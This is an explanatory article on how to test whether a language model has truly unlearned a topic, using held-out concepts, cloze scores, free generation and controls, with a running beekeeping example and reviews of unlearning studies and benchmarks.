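# Testing whether a language model has lost a topic: held-out concepts, cloze scores and free generation

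## What it means for a model to lose a topic

Machine unlearning means removing particular information or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text, and it can learn things that someone later wants removed, such as private records, copyrighted novels or hazardous biology. What it learns about a subject is spread across billions of parameters along with everything else it has learned, so that knowledge cannot be deleted like a file. Developers instead train the model a little further in a way meant to damage only the unwanted part, and then have to test whether that part is gone.

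When developers want a model to lose a subject rather than a single record, the target topic is the whole body of knowledge it should lose. No one can write all of that down, so developers collect a sample of texts or questions about the topic, called the forget set, and train the model to forget it. A second collection, the retain set, represents everything the model should keep. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that most training-based methods minimise a weighted sum of a removal loss on the target, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, and sometimes a penalty for moving far from the original parameters. The crudest removal loss, gradient ascent, is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so each training step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

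In a hypothetical example, a developer wants a model to lose the topic of beekeeping. The forget set covers hives, smokers (bellows-driven cans used to calm a colony) and queen rearing. It leaves out propolis, the resin that bees gather and use as glue; swarming, in which part of a colony leaves with a queen to nest elsewhere; and foulbrood, a bacterial disease of the larvae. Wasps and silkworm farming are related to beekeeping but not part of it. The developer hopes that training on the forget set will also remove the model's knowledge of propolis, swarming and foulbrood, but leave its knowledge of wasps and silkworm farming intact.

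### The standard of ignorance

The surest way to make a model ignorant of beekeeping is to keep beekeeping out of its training data. Retraining on everything else gives a comparable reference model that never saw the topic, and unlearning succeeds to the extent that the unlearned model behaves like this reference. Xu and colleagues define a strict version, exact unlearning. Because training involves chance, they require unlearning to yield the same distribution over parameters as retraining would. Agreement on any finite list of prompts is not enough to establish this.

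Retraining a large model only for comparison takes too much compute, so researchers build small artificial datasets that make retraining practical. For *TOFU*, Maini and Lipton (2024) invented 200 authors and supplied 20 questions and answers about each. *TULIP* (2026), which uses this benchmark, describes the usual procedure. The forget set holds 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and the reference model trains only on the others. Each model receives a score on every question, and a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of the unlearned model's scores with that of the reference model's. The p-value is the measure of "forget quality", and a high value means that the test detected no difference between the models. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 on the 1% split, against a maximum of 1. That split has only 40 questions, 20 for each of two authors,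 so the test will miss many real differences.

The comparison is harder to make for a real topic. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's full pre-training data is typically unavailable, so outsiders could not retrain the model even if they could afford to.

Held-out concepts also raise a conceptual problem, because a model can learn them from data outside the forget set. Suppose the developer removes exactly the forget set from the training data and retrains. The new model has not been trained on the pages about hives, smokers and queens, but it has been trained on every page about propolis, so it will still answer questions about propolis well. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", takes this retrained model as the proper reference and points out that it may still produce the supposedly lost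 information if the remaining data contains it. By that standard, an unlearned model can recite the symptoms of foulbrood without having failed, provided the remaining data covers them.

*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two aims of unlearning. Data-level unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents, which suits a privacy request. Knowledge-level unlearning aims to remove whatever a model could learn or derive from those documents, which is what people usually want when the motive is copyright or safety. Losing a topic is a knowledge-level aim, so the reference model must be one trained without the whole topic, not just without the forget set. That model could still get some beekeeping questions right, because it might have learned about swarms from a text on locusts, or could guess from the word "foulbrood" that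 something has gone bad. A model therefore fails a question about beekeeping if it does no better than the reference model would.

A topic also includes knowledge and skills that are not written out in any sentence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes observed information, which appears literally in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from that data, and from higher-order concepts, which are complex knowledge and skills formed by combining the other two. A line in a beekeeping manual is observed information. The ability to diagnose a sick colony from a description is a higher-order concept, and no document contains it in a form that someone could delete.

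### What success on the forget set leaves open

After unlearning, a model may answer wrongly when asked what a smoker is for. It may have lost the fact, or it may have learned to avoid one string of words after one kind of question. In the second case, called suppression, the fact is still in the parameters and a different question can elicit it. Scores on the forget set look the same in both cases, because training pushed the model to fail on that material.

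Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers guard against this by testing on data kept out of training. Jia and colleagues observe that unlearning has no natural equivalent, because the forget set is the data to be removed and nobody has defined what lies near it. They tested a Llama-3-8B model that had unlearned a fantasy novel by scoring sentences from the novel's fan fiction with a standard metric. The further a sentence lay from the novel in the model's internal representation, the more likely the metric was to class it as not unlearned. However, the model seems to have trained on the fan fiction as well as the novel, which weakens the evidence because the model could remember the fan fiction from that training.

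Their main experiment avoids this. They generated sentences that a model becomes more confident of after training on the forget set, while pushing the model's representations of these sentences away from those of the forget set. They counted scores on the two sets as disagreeing if the means were more than half a pooled standard deviation apart. Across 18 unlearned models and seven metrics, the scores disagreed in 61.1% of cases, mostly because the generated sentences showed less forgetting. The procedure deliberately searches for sentences that expose remaining knowledge, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary question would do so. The result does show that a model can score well for forgetting on the forget set but poorly on text that carries related knowledge.

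### Three meanings of "held out"

If the forget set cannot settle the matter, evaluators need questions from outside it, and papers call several different things "held out".

A held-out phrasing is a new wording of, or an indirect question about, a fact that the forget set covered. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question refers to "the disaster of January 1986" without naming Challenger. The paper counts a fact as forgotten only if no wording brings it out. One small Llama model had been trained to forget the disaster using an earlier dataset and RMU, a method that redirects the model's internal activations on forget-set text. Direct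 questions still brought out 4% of the facts, direct and indirect questions together brought out 80%, and reverse questions brought out 100%.

A held-out concept, such as propolis, is a part of the target topic that the forget set never covers in any wording. Because no training step acted on the concept, the model passes only if forgetting spreads to it from what the forget set does cover.

A neighbour concept lies outside the topic, and the model should keep it. Confusingly, "held out" often describes material outside the topic, on which the model should do well. Peleg and colleagues use the phrase for distant topics that they kept out of the retain set in training, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* speaks of "held-out retain data". Many benchmarks hardly test neighbours, so a model that lost silkworms along with bees would pass them. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that they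 measure forgetting on the forget set and usefulness on material with no conceptual link to it, such as general-knowledge exams.

| Question | Relation to the forget set | After successful unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| What does a beekeeper use to calm a colony? | In the forget set | Fails |
| Which tool in an apiary burns burlap or pine needles? | Held-out phrasing | Fails |
| Which bacterial disease turns honeybee larvae brown and ropy? | Held-out concept | Fails |
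| What do silkworms eat? | Neighbour concept | Answers correctly |

Whether an unlisted fact counts as a held-out concept or as a neighbour depends on where the developer drew the topic's boundary, so the same answer can be a success under one boundary and a failure under another. Peleg and colleagues define each topic as a list of 25 facts, all covered by the training questions. The model must retain other facts about the Challenger orbiter, such as the year of its first flight. Their test checks phrasings and neighbours strictly but contains no held-out concepts, because the list is the whole topic. Xu and colleagues, in *From Domains to Instances*, would call such a request instance-level, whereas a domain-level request is to remove a broad subject that nobody can list in full. For a domain such as beekeeping, the evaluator has to fix the boundary before testing, because otherwise any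 result could be interpreted as correct.

### Two ways of asking

An evaluator can pose a question as a sentence that stops just before the answer, such as "Honeybees seal the cracks in their hive with a sticky resin, and beekeepers call this resin". The model doesn't need to write anything. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to "propolis" as the continuation, and this probability is the cloze score. A multiple-choice question, by contrast, shows the model the right answer among the options.

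The other form is free generation, in which the model writes its own text from an open prompt: "A beekeeper cannot lift the frames out of a hive because something brown has glued them in place. What is it, and where did it come from?" A person or a second language model then grades the answer. The grader can assess things that a cloze score doesn't measure, such as whether a model that lacks the fact still writes a fluent and relevant reply or produces incoherent text.

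The word "cloze" comes from research on journalism. In *Cloze Procedure*, Taylor (1953) proposed measuring how readable a passage is by deleting words and counting how many a reader can restore. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, the name derives from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor deleted words mechanically, and he contrasted this with the school test in which the examiner blanks out a word because it carries a fact. Unlearning researchers choose words that carry facts, so their "cloze" is closer to the school test than to Taylor's procedure.

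Language teachers have long used fill-in-the-blank questions without answer options. Matsumori, Okuoka and colleagues (2022) note in *Mask and Cloze* that these questions give fewer clues than multiple choice, but work only if the gap accepts a single answer. When they gave 40 automatically generated questions to 40 native English speakers, the answers matched the intended word about 41% of the time. For "She impressed me as a rather ___ but pleasant woman", nobody supplied the intended "serious". These people knew the word, but the sentence allowed others. Similarly, a low cloze score is poor evidence that a model has lost anything if the sentence allows several answers.

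### The Harry Potter study

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early and influential attempt to make a language model lose a topic, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) used both forms of question. They tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from the chat version of Llama2-7b, an open model from Meta, in about one GPU-hour. Pre-training the model had taken over 184,000 GPU-hours. For each token of the books, they wanted to know what a model that had never trained on them would have predicted, which is the reference-model ideal applied one token at a time.

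No such model existed, so they estimated its predictions. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down every token whose score rose as a result:

generic score = baseline score − α × max(0, reinforced score − baseline score)

Here "reinforced" refers to the further-trained copy, and α was 5. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with a generic substitute for each ("Skyball" for Quidditch). They ran the original model on the substituted text to get its predictions. They then combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the original model to make the resulting generic predictions when it read the real text.

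The completion test used 300 prompts, each based on a passage drawn at random from the books. GPT-4 sorted the model's continuations by how much familiarity with the books they showed, and a name or detail unique to the books counted five times as much as an unprompted mention of a wizard. For the probability test, the two researchers adapted 30 of these prompts so that the next token alone would reveal knowledge of the books, then added up the probability the model gave to tokens specific to them. Over 120 training steps, the completion score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 and the probability score from 0.244 to 0.006. When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the trained model answered with a talking cat and a dragon. Its scores on seven common benchmarks each fell by less than three percentage points.

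The agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems. The 30 prompts were a subset of the 300, and all 300 came from the books, which the forget set contained in full. Both tests therefore measured whether the model had forgotten material from the forget set when it was reworded, and neither tested a held-out concept. GPT-4's grading was also inaccurate enough that Eldan and Russinovich inspected the final model's completions by hand.

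Eldan and Russinovich reported some leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series, and it still completed a sentence about an insult in the wizarding world with "Mudblood". They judged that none of this went beyond what a reader could learn from Wikipedia, and speculated that it survived because the forget set did not cover material outside the novels, such as merchandise and the theme park. That explanation is consistent with a model that forgets only what it is trained to forget, but it explains these two leaks poorly, since both words appear in the novels.

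Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to attack it. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concluded that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reported that, when asked in Russian, the unlearned model readily identifies Dumbledore as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, likewise concluded that the method had not fully eliminated the knowledge, and proposed judging such attempts on more than familiarity. Their ideal model lacks the target knowledge, keeps its other abilities, writes coherently when a prompt touches the lost topic, and withstands deliberate efforts to bring the topic back.

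## How to build probes on concepts the forget set left out

Testing whether forgetting spreads beyond the forget set requires held-out concepts, and the Harry Potter study did not run this test. A developer still assembling the forget set can withhold some concepts on purpose, while an outside evaluator given a finished set has to find out which concepts it lacks. The steps are nearly the same either way, and most come before writing any questions.

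### Stating the boundary and listing the concepts

The evaluator starts with a written rule for what counts as part of the topic. Xu and colleagues express such a rule as a function that assigns any text to a subject, so the topic is every text the function assigns to "beekeeping". Someone still has to decide whether that includes texts about mead, wild bumblebees, or the varroa mite, which entomologists study as a parasite and beekeepers fight as a pest.

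Where to draw the topic's boundary depends on why the developer wants the topic gone. The running example in *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a model that should forget Stephen King. It should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know that the novel's protagonist is Jack Torrance. That makes sense if King himself asked for removal, but if a publisher wanted his novels removed, still knowing about Torrance would be a failure. No experiment can settle which boundary is correct, so the written rule has to cover doubtful cases too. For beekeeping, the rule might be "what a person needs to know to keep honeybees in hives", which includes varroa and excludes mead and bumblebees.

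The next step is to list the topic's concepts. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to produce such a list as the first stage of writing a forget set in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. The model generated ten subdomains, then 20 bullet points on each subdomain for each of four reader levels, from primary school to PhD, for a total of 800 points. An evaluator can stop there and use the points as the list. Xu and colleagues instead ask the target model for the concepts, so that the list reflects that model's knowledge.

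Shah and colleagues also question the target model, but they use its answers to choose the next questions. They ask about the starting subject, split the reply into single facts, ask about each new thing those facts mention, and repeat, adding fewer items at each step. This produces a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a relation between two things, such as (honeybees, seal gaps with, propolis). When they started from famous people, three steps produced an average of about 140 items per person.

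A model will not list everything it has learned about a topic, and if the same model wrote the forget set, its list may have the same gaps as that set. The index of a printed beekeeping manual is a convenient second source. From the two sources, the evaluator might collect 40 concepts under headings such as equipment, colony life, diseases and hive products.

### Splitting by concept

The evaluator should assign each concept entirely to the forget set or the test set, and remove every passage about a withheld concept from the forget set. A random split of sentences doesn't work because the same concept can end up in both sets. Propolis, for example, comes up in passages about hive tools, winter preparation and products for sale. If some of those passages stay in the forget set, the test covers only new phrasings of a concept the forget set already contains.

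The evaluator should choose the withheld concepts at random within each heading, because a hand-picked selection may favour obscure ones on which the model already performed poorly. Rotation is better still if there is enough computing time. The evaluator divides the 40 concepts into four groups and runs unlearning four times, each time starting from the original model and withholding a different group. Each concept is then withheld once and included three times, so the evaluator can directly compare how far performance on propolis falls with and without propolis in the forget set.

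A withheld concept must also be one that a model cannot work out from the other material. For example, texts on queen rearing describe the large cells in which bees raise queens, and may mention that crowded colonies build many of them. If a held-out question asks what a row of such cells is a sign of, the answer is swarming, but a model might fail simply because it has lost the facts about queen cells. Its failure would then show that it could no longer infer the answer from those facts, not that forgetting had spread to a new concept.

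The opposite error occurs when a model has lost a fact but reconstructs it from others that survive. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), which concentrates on this case, collects supporting paths for each target fact. These are chains of other facts from which a model could rebuild the target. The paper rates the model's confidence in a path by the fact it is least sure of, and counts the path as broken once the model gets any of its facts wrong. An evaluator can use the same idea to discard a held-out question when a short path leads to its answer from facts in the forget set or the retain set. A cruder check, which needs no graph, is to give the covered texts to someone who knows nothing about beekeeping and see whether that person can answer the held-out questions.

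The held-out concepts still have to belong to the same topic as the forget set. If a model has forgotten bee smokers but remembers Gothic arches, that doesn't show the unlearning failed. Propolis and swarming are suitable because any beekeeping manual covers both, but a reader can't deduce one from the other.

### Searching for leaks

Removing the obvious passages rarely removes every trace of a withheld concept, so the evaluator searches the forget set for remaining mentions, starting with names and synonyms. Propolis is also called "bee glue", and American foulbrood may appear as "AFB" or under the name of its bacterium, *Paenibacillus larvae*. Shah and colleagues find such aliases by asking a model whether two names refer to the same thing.

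Definitions and descriptions are harder to find. A passage on hive tools may describe prying apart frames that the bees have glued together, which reveals a good deal about propolis without naming it. A text search will miss this, so a person or a language model has to read the passages closest in meaning to the concept's definition. For models that take images as well as text, images can also reveal the concept. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) uses one image of each subject for unlearning and reserves another for evaluation, so that failure on a single photograph is not mistaken for forgetting the subject.

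The retain set needs the same search. If it contains an article on natural resins with a paragraph about propolis, training protects the model's knowledge of propolis, so retaining that knowledge is weak evidence of how far forgetting spreads.

Such overlap can be extensive. *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined MUSE, a benchmark that uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues converted its forget texts and retain texts into two knowledge graphs and deleted from the first every fact that also appeared in the second. This removed about a third of the facts, leaving 16,912 of 24,763 for news and 27,254 of 41,123 for books. They report that the shared facts had raised a word-overlap measure of remembered knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%.

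A language model then wrote questions about each remaining fact. Those facts all come from the forget set, so the questions do not test held-out concepts. To find held-out concepts, an evaluator can reverse the subtraction by building a graph of the whole topic and removing every fact found in the forget texts. The remaining facts are candidates for probes, but they would need checking by hand. When Jiang and colleagues assessed a sample of their automatically extracted facts, 76% of the news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate.

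### Concepts that WMDP holds out by accident

WMDP, a widely used benchmark for removing hazardous knowledge, illustrates the problems that arise when the questions and the forget texts do not match. It pairs multiple-choice questions on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity with texts for the model to forget. Researchers usually treat a drop in accuracy towards 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, as evidence that the model has lost the subject.

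The forget texts do not cover every concept in the questions. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap by searching the forget texts for keywords from each correct answer, which they defined as words of seven or more characters, excluding common function words. They found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the 1,987 cyber questions.

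Even a match is weak evidence that the texts teach the answer. Hu and colleagues inspected five matches, all from the cyber questions, and judged four incidental. One answer mentioned a special character in a password, and the search matched it to the word "Specially" in a document about memory on Android phones. Another answer, about a program's return address, matched a passage on network addresses. The one genuine match was for a command that the texts demonstrate in a slightly different setting.

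From this they estimate that the forget texts teach roughly 10–15% of the cyber questions, although a fifth of 46.1% is only about 9%. Five matches are too few to support either figure. Even in a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%, so the texts might teach almost none of the questions or as many as a third. These were the first five matches rather than a random sample, and none came from biology. The search can also undercount, because it misses synonyms and any answer made up of short words.

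The exact share is therefore unknown, but a large part of the cyber benchmark is held out by accident. A single accuracy figure combines questions on covered concepts, questions on held-out concepts, and tests of skills that memorising text would not provide, such as working out what a short program prints.

This makes comparisons between methods hard to interpret. The method in *SHRED* lowers cyber accuracy by only three to five points, whereas RMU, which redirects internal activations, lowers it much further. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU disrupting reasoning about the whole domain, including questions the forget texts never taught. That explanation favours their own method, and a developer who wants to remove the whole domain might prefer RMU's wider effect. Testing whether the damage extends beyond the domain requires questions on neighbour concepts.

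Results on the same questions also depend heavily on the forget set. Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to a Llama-3-8B model with several sets of biology texts. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the benchmark's own expert-selected texts and to 49.2% with the synthetic textbook. It was 71.2% with a set that GPT-4o-mini wrote when asked to list key facts about biosecurity. The sets differ in style as well as coverage, so these figures do not isolate the effect of coverage, but they show why an evaluator should publish which concepts the forget set contained along with the results.

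### Choosing and writing the questions

The evaluator first puts each question to the original model and drops those it gets wrong, as Shah and colleagues do, because unlearning can't remove facts the model never learned. One correct answer is not enough to show that the model learned a fact if the question is easy to guess. Suppose a model has learned 40% of the facts in a four-option test and guesses the rest. It answers 55% of the questions correctly, and more than a quarter of those answers are lucky guesses. If the evaluator keeps only these questions and asks them again with the options reshuffled, the same model will score about 80%, down from 100%, without any unlearning.

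*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a fact as known only if the model produces it consistently over repeated samples. Open questions also help. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) criticises the yes/no questions in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, because a model without the knowledge can get half of them right by guessing. Its own test has 100 questions about lesser-known historical topics, and the answers are specific dates, names or places. Whatever the format, after choosing the questions, the evaluator should test the original model again on new wordings of them and use that score as the baseline.

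The forget set can also fail to match what the model knows, which Kim and colleagues call forget-set misalignment. They trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors, then used gradient ascent to make it forget five of the ten. In a second version, the forget set also contained five facts per author that the model had never learned. The extra facts made little difference to how well the model forgot the five known ones, whose average probability ended at 0.29 with the extra facts and 0.31 without them. But the probability of correct answers about other authors, initially 0.995, fell to 0.41 with the extra facts and 0.66 without them. A developer who pads a beekeeping forget set with obscure facts may therefore harm the model generally, and it could then fail the held-out questions because of that harm rather than because it has forgotten beekeeping.

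The probes and the training text should have different writers. Language models have habitual phrasings, and a model that has learned to fail on text in one style may answer correctly when the style changes. If GPT-4o-mini wrote the forget set, a person or a different model should write the probes, working from a source outside the forget set. For the same reason, Peleg and colleagues keep their indirect questions out of training. It also helps to have a second reader check the questions. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini writes each question, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviews it, and people decide the doubtful cases. Such review catches ambiguous questions, but it does not remove a style that the training and test questions share.

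A writer who has only the manual's entry for propolis might ask: "Every spring a beekeeper scrapes something brown and sticky off the edges of the frames. What is it, and what did the bees use it for?" The writer could also ask why frames are harder to lift out of one hive than another. Both questions are about propolis but don't repeat its dictionary definition.

### Neighbours and controls

A model that fails questions about propolis may have lost its knowledge of beekeeping, or it may have become worse at everything. To tell which, the evaluator also needs questions from just outside the topic and from far outside it.

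Shao and colleagues give unusually precise rules for choosing a neighbour. The two topics must come from the same field and period, have a similar level of generality and support the same kinds of fact, but refer to different things and have different answers. Their example pairs Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, another major Atlantic hurricane of 2024. They reject pairs in which one topic contains the other. They then match single facts by relation and type of answer, so that a question about the damage from one storm has a counterpart about the other. In their experiments, models could keep near-original scores on a general benchmark while losing much of this matched knowledge. Applied to beekeeping, the same rules might give:

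| Held-out concept | Held-out question | Matched neighbour question |
|---|---|---|
| Propolis | Which sticky substance do honeybees use to seal gaps in the hive? | Which gum holds the silk threads of a cocoon together? |
| Foulbrood | Which disease makes dead honeybee larvae brown and ropy? | Which disease covers silkworms with dark, pepper-like spots? |
| Swarming | How does one honeybee colony become two? | How does a common wasp colony begin in spring? |

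The original model should score about equally well on the concepts in both columns. If it scores poorly on pébrine, the silkworm disease, the evaluator needs to pair foulbrood with another concept.

Evaluators can also test neighbouring facts at different distances from the forgotten ones. Shah and colleagues test facts one and two links away in their graph. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* samples 30 facts from within three links of the entities that each target fact connects, and leaves out any that could help to rebuild the target. An evaluator who records these distances can see whether the damage fades quickly or reaches well beyond the forget set.

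Unrelated controls, such as questions about Roman roads, should have the same format and difficulty as the held-out questions. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how misleading a result can be without a comparison. In the version where the forget set held only known facts, the average probability of the five facts it omitted fell from 0.996 to 0.624, which looks like forgetting that has spread to the rest of what the model knew about each author. Over the same training, though, facts about entirely different authors fell from 0.995 to 0.658. The useful quantity is a difference:

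spread = fall on held-out facts − fall on control facts

The difference here is 0.372 − 0.337, or about 0.04, so almost all the apparent spread was general damage. The same subtraction for the facts in the forget set gives about 0.35.

If training protects the retain set, the controls need to come from outside it. A typical run keeps scores on the retain set high, so general damage to everything else would look like forgetting that had spread from the forget set. Kim and colleagues used plain gradient ascent with no retain term, so both groups of facts were equally exposed.

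A model may need to unlearn the harmful uses of a concept but keep the benign ones. For example, a developer might want it to refuse advice on hiding antibiotic residues in honey but still explain why laboratories test for them. *ConceptGuard*, a benchmark, probes such cases with 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples on 68 concepts, including encryption and social engineering. A second language model grades the replies. The score, called contextual separation, is the average helpfulness of replies to the benign examples minus the average harmfulness of replies to the harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best unlearning method scored 0.31, while a reference model trained only on the benign examples scored 0.62.

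These probes have the authorship problem described above. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful examples and GPT-5 the benign ones, so a model might separate the two by style rather than intent. The test questions also derive from the training examples, so none of the 68 concepts is held out. To test spread, an evaluator would have to withhold both the harmful and the benign uses of some concepts from training.

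### How many concepts a test needs

Ten prompts about propolis are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If a model has lost the concept it will probably fail most of them, and if it has kept the concept it will probably pass most. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

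Here m is the number of prompts per concept and ρ is the correlation between results for two prompts on the same concept. Suppose there are 12 held-out concepts with ten prompts each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 120 prompts carry as much information as about 22 independent ones. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points, whereas ignoring the correlation would give 9.

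Writing more prompts per concept hardly helps. With 100 prompts on each of the 12 concepts, the evaluator has 1,200 prompts worth about 24 independent ones, and the limit is 12 / 0.5 = 24 however many more are added. Spreading the original 120 prompts over 60 concepts, with two on each, would make them worth 80. These figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between prompts on the same concept, which the evaluator should replace with a value measured in a pilot run. At a correlation of 0.1, the original design would be worth about 63 independent prompts.

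Large benchmarks can also contain many related questions. Jiang and colleagues wrote 69,609 news questions, about four for each fact, and found 4,688 exactly remembered answers in the model before unlearning, where MUSE's own 100 questions had found 33. The count rose because the set was larger, while the rate fell from 33% to about 7%. Shao and colleagues sensibly handle repeated wordings by averaging the four versions of each question before averaging across facts. But facts about the same concept may still rise and fall together, so the evaluator should compute the margin of error from the concepts.

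Cybersecurity supplies 302 of the pairs in *ConceptGuard*, so it counts for far more in the overall score than a rare concept does. Giving every concept equal weight instead raises RMU's separation on Llama from 0.31 to 0.36.

A narrow topic may not have 60 separate concepts to withhold, but rotating the held-out set across runs makes it possible to test every concept it does have. Over four unlearning runs, each of the 40 beekeeping concepts is held out once. With three prompts per concept and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts on the same concept, the design effect is 2, so the 120 prompts give about as much information as 60 independent ones, provided that results for different concepts in the same run are independent.

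## Experiments on whether forgetting reaches unseen material

Few experiments withhold whole concepts from a topic and compare them with controls. Most studies of whether forgetting generalises instead hold out new examples of a skill, text derived from the forget set, new questions about the same facts, or facts left out of a later round of retraining. Success in one of these designs does not imply success in another, and little of the evidence bears on a held-out concept such as propolis.

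### New examples of a skill

In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) tried to make a model forget skills, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment) or answering school science questions. They cut every item down to two options, the right answer and one wrong one, so a model that guesses scores 50%. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7b on the correct answers. Then they trained it on the same questions with an answer picked at random on each pass, and tested it on unseen questions from the same task.

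They measured the result in two ways:

forget gap = accuracy after forgetting − 0.5

forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − 0.5)

The ratio is useful because models with the same final accuracy can have forgotten different amounts. A model that ends at 55% has lost most of a skill if fine-tuning had raised its accuracy to 95%, which gives a ratio of 0.89. If fine-tuning had raised it only to 56%, the ratio is 0.17.

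In every task the random answers changed the model's behaviour on the questions it trained on. Accuracy on new questions varied widely, as a selection of the tasks shows:

| Task | Skill | Accuracy on new questions after forgetting with 100 examples | With up to 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 66% | 50% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 71% | 69% |
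| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| RTE | Entailment | 57% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment in varied kinds of text | 61% | 79% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forgetting tends to spread in entailment and grammar tasks but to stop at the training items in commonsense tasks. The division is loose, since accuracy stayed at 79% on MultiNLI and 97% on WNLI, which are both entailment tasks. For some tasks, a larger forget set does seem to help forgetting spread, although they argue that the number of training examples does not explain the differences. Of the 19 tasks whose accuracies they list, eight fell to 50% with the larger set and none did with 100 examples.

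The 50% figures also need care because each run ended after 100 passes or as soon as accuracy on the test questions dropped below 50%, whichever came first. This rule stops a run at a favourable moment, especially in tasks with few test questions, where scores fluctuate more. A result of 50% therefore shows that accuracy fell to the level of guessing, but it might have risen again with more training.

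The team also trained the model on random answers to one task and tested it on another. A model trained on random answers to science questions still answered other science questions correctly but began to guess at entailment. The results depended more on which task was tested than on which task the model had been trained to forget. An evaluator who saw only the entailment result might conclude that entailment had been the target, when training on a different task would have had the same effect. This is a strong reason to include controls from outside the topic.

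Forgetting spread further on tasks where the model had been less confident of its answers and on tasks whose questions produced similar internal representations. Both relations were weak, and neither property predicted which individual questions the model would forget. If the relation with similarity also holds for facts, which this experiment did not test, a varied topic such as beekeeping would be harder to remove using only a sample of it than a narrow topic would.

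### Text and questions derived from the forget set

The generated sentences of Jia and colleagues come closer to the problem of a topic, because they carry knowledge related to the forget set without repeating it. The overall figure of 61.1% disagreement hides large differences between the three subjects that the researchers had models unlearn. Each subject has 42 comparisons, from six unlearned models and seven metrics:

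| Subject | Comparisons that disagree | Of these, generated sentences showed less forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| A fantasy novel | 38 of 42 | 38 |
| Toxic online comments | 17 of 42 | 15 |
| Biological weapons | 22 of 42 | 15 |

Across all three subjects, 68 of 126 comparisons (54%) suggested that knowledge survived outside the forget set. In the other nine comparisons where the generated sentences and the forget set disagreed, the generated sentences looked more thoroughly forgotten. The share suggesting survival was 90% for the novel and about 36% for each of the other two subjects, so a developer who wants to remove hazardous biology can't assume that the novel's result applies.

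The generated sentences might have drifted away from the subject, so Jia and colleagues checked this for the novel by grouping sentences by theme. About 90% of the generated sentences fell into groups made up mainly of forget-set sentences, even though the retain set was much larger.

A harder problem is that the comparison uses only scores taken after unlearning. A language model wrote the generated sentences, and the procedure discarded those to which the model assigned a low probability. Some of the remaining sentences may have been easier to predict than the novel's own prose even before unlearning. An evaluator would need to compare how far each set of scores fell to separate this effect from surviving knowledge. The gap between the two sets of scores also grew as the researchers required sentences further from the forget set. This could be because forgetting fades with distance or because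 the more distant sentences also differ more in kind.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests forgetting with questions instead of sentence scores. Its benchmark, UGBench, takes a fact the model should forget, such as that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, and tests it in four further ways. One question is a rewording, and another uses Charles's full name, Charles Philip Arthur George. A reversed question asks who William's father is. A "one-hop" question asks for the birthday of Charles's son, which a model would normally work out using the forgotten fact.

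The researchers tested 13 existing unlearning methods on questions about invented authors, the Harry Potter books and general facts. On general facts, after gradient ascent, the small model Phi-1.3B still gave the correct answer an average probability of 70% on reversed questions, 83% on questions with another name, and 91% on one-hop questions. A reference model trained without the forget set gave it 17–19%. Across all 13 methods, the probability on one-hop questions ranged from 68% to 95%.

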